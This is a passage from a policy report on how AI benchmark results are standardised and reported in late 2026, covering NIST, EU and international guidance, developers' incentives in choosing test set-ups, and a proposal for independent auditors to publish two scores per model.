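The method probably helped too, because multiplying results by a fixed factor is cheaper than making a new calibrator, and a laboratory can apply the same factor to a patient's older results. Hishinuma's list gives factors for six of the ten assays. Three more were due to get factors, and Ortho planned a new kit for the tenth.

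### AI guidance in late 2026

The United States has no regulator that licenses AI models the way Japan's ministry licenses assays. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Following it is voluntary. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces another of the agency's reports, on statistical methods.

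The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In November the centre released another draft, on measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

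NIST has also begun a programme that tests models on questions developers have not seen, using data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text.

The centre has worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%. Because Scale keeps the data private and ran all the models itself, these scores should be easier to compare than developers' own. But they cover only one subject and don't change how developers run other benchmarks.

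The centre has little money or independence to do more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on models. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. That could bring the centre more influence, but critics fear it will also let politics affect its findings.

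The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a model evaluation must show internal validity (the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds in real use) and reproducibility. The code does not require developers to use the same harness, so two developers could meet all three requirements and still publish scores that readers can't compare.

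ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Companies can choose to be certified, but certification does not assess whether their benchmark scores are comparable.

The network of safety institutes that ran the joint tests described earlier is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide recommends always scoring models' answers in the same way, but it allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do. It also recommends that evaluators record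 the settings they tried, the company that served the model and whether safeguards were on. The guide is advice for outside evaluators, so developers don't have to follow it, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents.

Some of the advice is hard to apply to small benchmarks. The guide suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test, so that evaluators don't tune prompts on the same questions they report scores for. On GPQA-Diamond, that would leave only 40 to 59 of the 198 questions for the final test, and the standard error for a score of 77% would rise from 3 points to between 5.5 and 6.7. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says larger benchmarks can use a smaller share for tuning.

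The guide also suggests checking that a model is working properly by giving it a separate set of about two to five questions and comparing its results with published scores. Even five questions are too few. If a fault cut a model's true score from 80% to 60%, the model would still get at least four of the five right about a third of the time.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and companies, focuses on reporting. Reuel and colleagues say that earlier reporting forms were not widely adopted, partly because people had to fill them in by hand. The coalition's Evaluation Cards take most of their information automatically from existing records, and evaluators can leave fields blank. This makes the cards easy to adopt but leaves many gaps. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the information in the coalition's format was available.

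### Why developers' incentives differ

A manufacturer gains little from a TSH assay that reads high, because a higher number doesn't make the test more useful. It keeps an old calibration mainly to avoid the cost of changing it, so an agreement that makes its rivals change at the same time can be enough to persuade it to switch.

A developer benefits directly from a high capability score, which can attract customers and investors. It may benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous skills, since a high one can mean extra safeguards or a delayed release. The developer can influence either score without falsifying anything, by choosing which test set-up to report.

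On GPQA-Diamond, the best and worst scores from four equally good set-ups would differ by about 6 points on average, purely by chance. A developer could use only genuine runs and still choose to report the highest score on a capability test and the lowest on a risk test.

Developers do not always act on the incentive to report low risk. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cyber skills, although this meant adding safeguards. A high cyber score may also attract customers who want a model to find flaws in their own software.

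Capability scores and risk scores therefore need different rules. A standard for capability scores has to limit how much a developer can tune its set-up to the test, but the same limits on a risk test could make a dangerous model look safe.

### Two scores from an outside auditor

One proposal would have an independent auditor test each new model with a standard set-up and with the developer's own. The developer would give the auditor access at least a week before release and say which benchmarks to run, and the auditor would commit to publishing both scores at launch. To protect its independence, the auditor would get funding from several sources and have no developers on its board.

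Testing the model and the whole product separately would avoid having to decide which one a score should describe. ARC Prize's two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 show that this can work on at least one benchmark. If the same auditor ran both tests and scored them the same way, a gap between the results would also be easier to interpret than a gap between an auditor's score and a developer's.

Developers could still advertise only the higher score, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. The auditor could reduce this problem by letting developers use its name only if they quote both scores. It would also need to choose the benchmarks itself, or at least a core set, because a developer that picks its own can leave out the ones its model does badly on.

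The computing cost looks manageable. Claude Fable 5's run on Terminal-Bench 2.1 cost $552. At that price, running ten benchmarks five times in each of two set-ups would cost about $55,000 per model, or roughly half a percent of the American centre's annual budget. The second set-up accounts for half of the cost. Skilled staff would probably cost more, since they would have to install an unfamiliar scaffold and look for faults under a deadline. Epoch AI found that hosting problems were worst for new models, and the HAL team found some of its grading errors only after publishing. A week may be too short to find such problems, so the auditor should label launch scores as provisional.

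Getting access before release is harder. A 2026 US order created a voluntary 30-day review window in which developers can give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest cyber skills, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government can't approve or block a release. Thirty days would give an auditor more time, but the window was designed for government agencies.

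Outsiders can't tell how the government tests these models either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore could not check an auditor's scores against the government's.

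Early access would also create problems for the auditor. If the auditor used the model through the developer's service, its private questions might leak into later training. Running the model on the auditor's own computers would avoid this, but developers may refuse to hand over their most valuable software. The developer might also change the model between the audit and the release. The auditor could check by rerunning some tasks on the public version, but with 200 tasks and a score near 70%, it could reliably detect only a change of about 9 points or more, assuming the two runs are independent.

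Large customers could make developers take part by refusing to buy a model without both scores. Car buyers have put similar pressure on carmakers. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997, and carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help to sell cars. But buyers have less reason to pay for a thorough test of whether a model could help someone attack a third party. For those risks, a government would probably have to require the audit. The EU is better placed to do so than the United States, because its law already requires evaluation of the most capable models.
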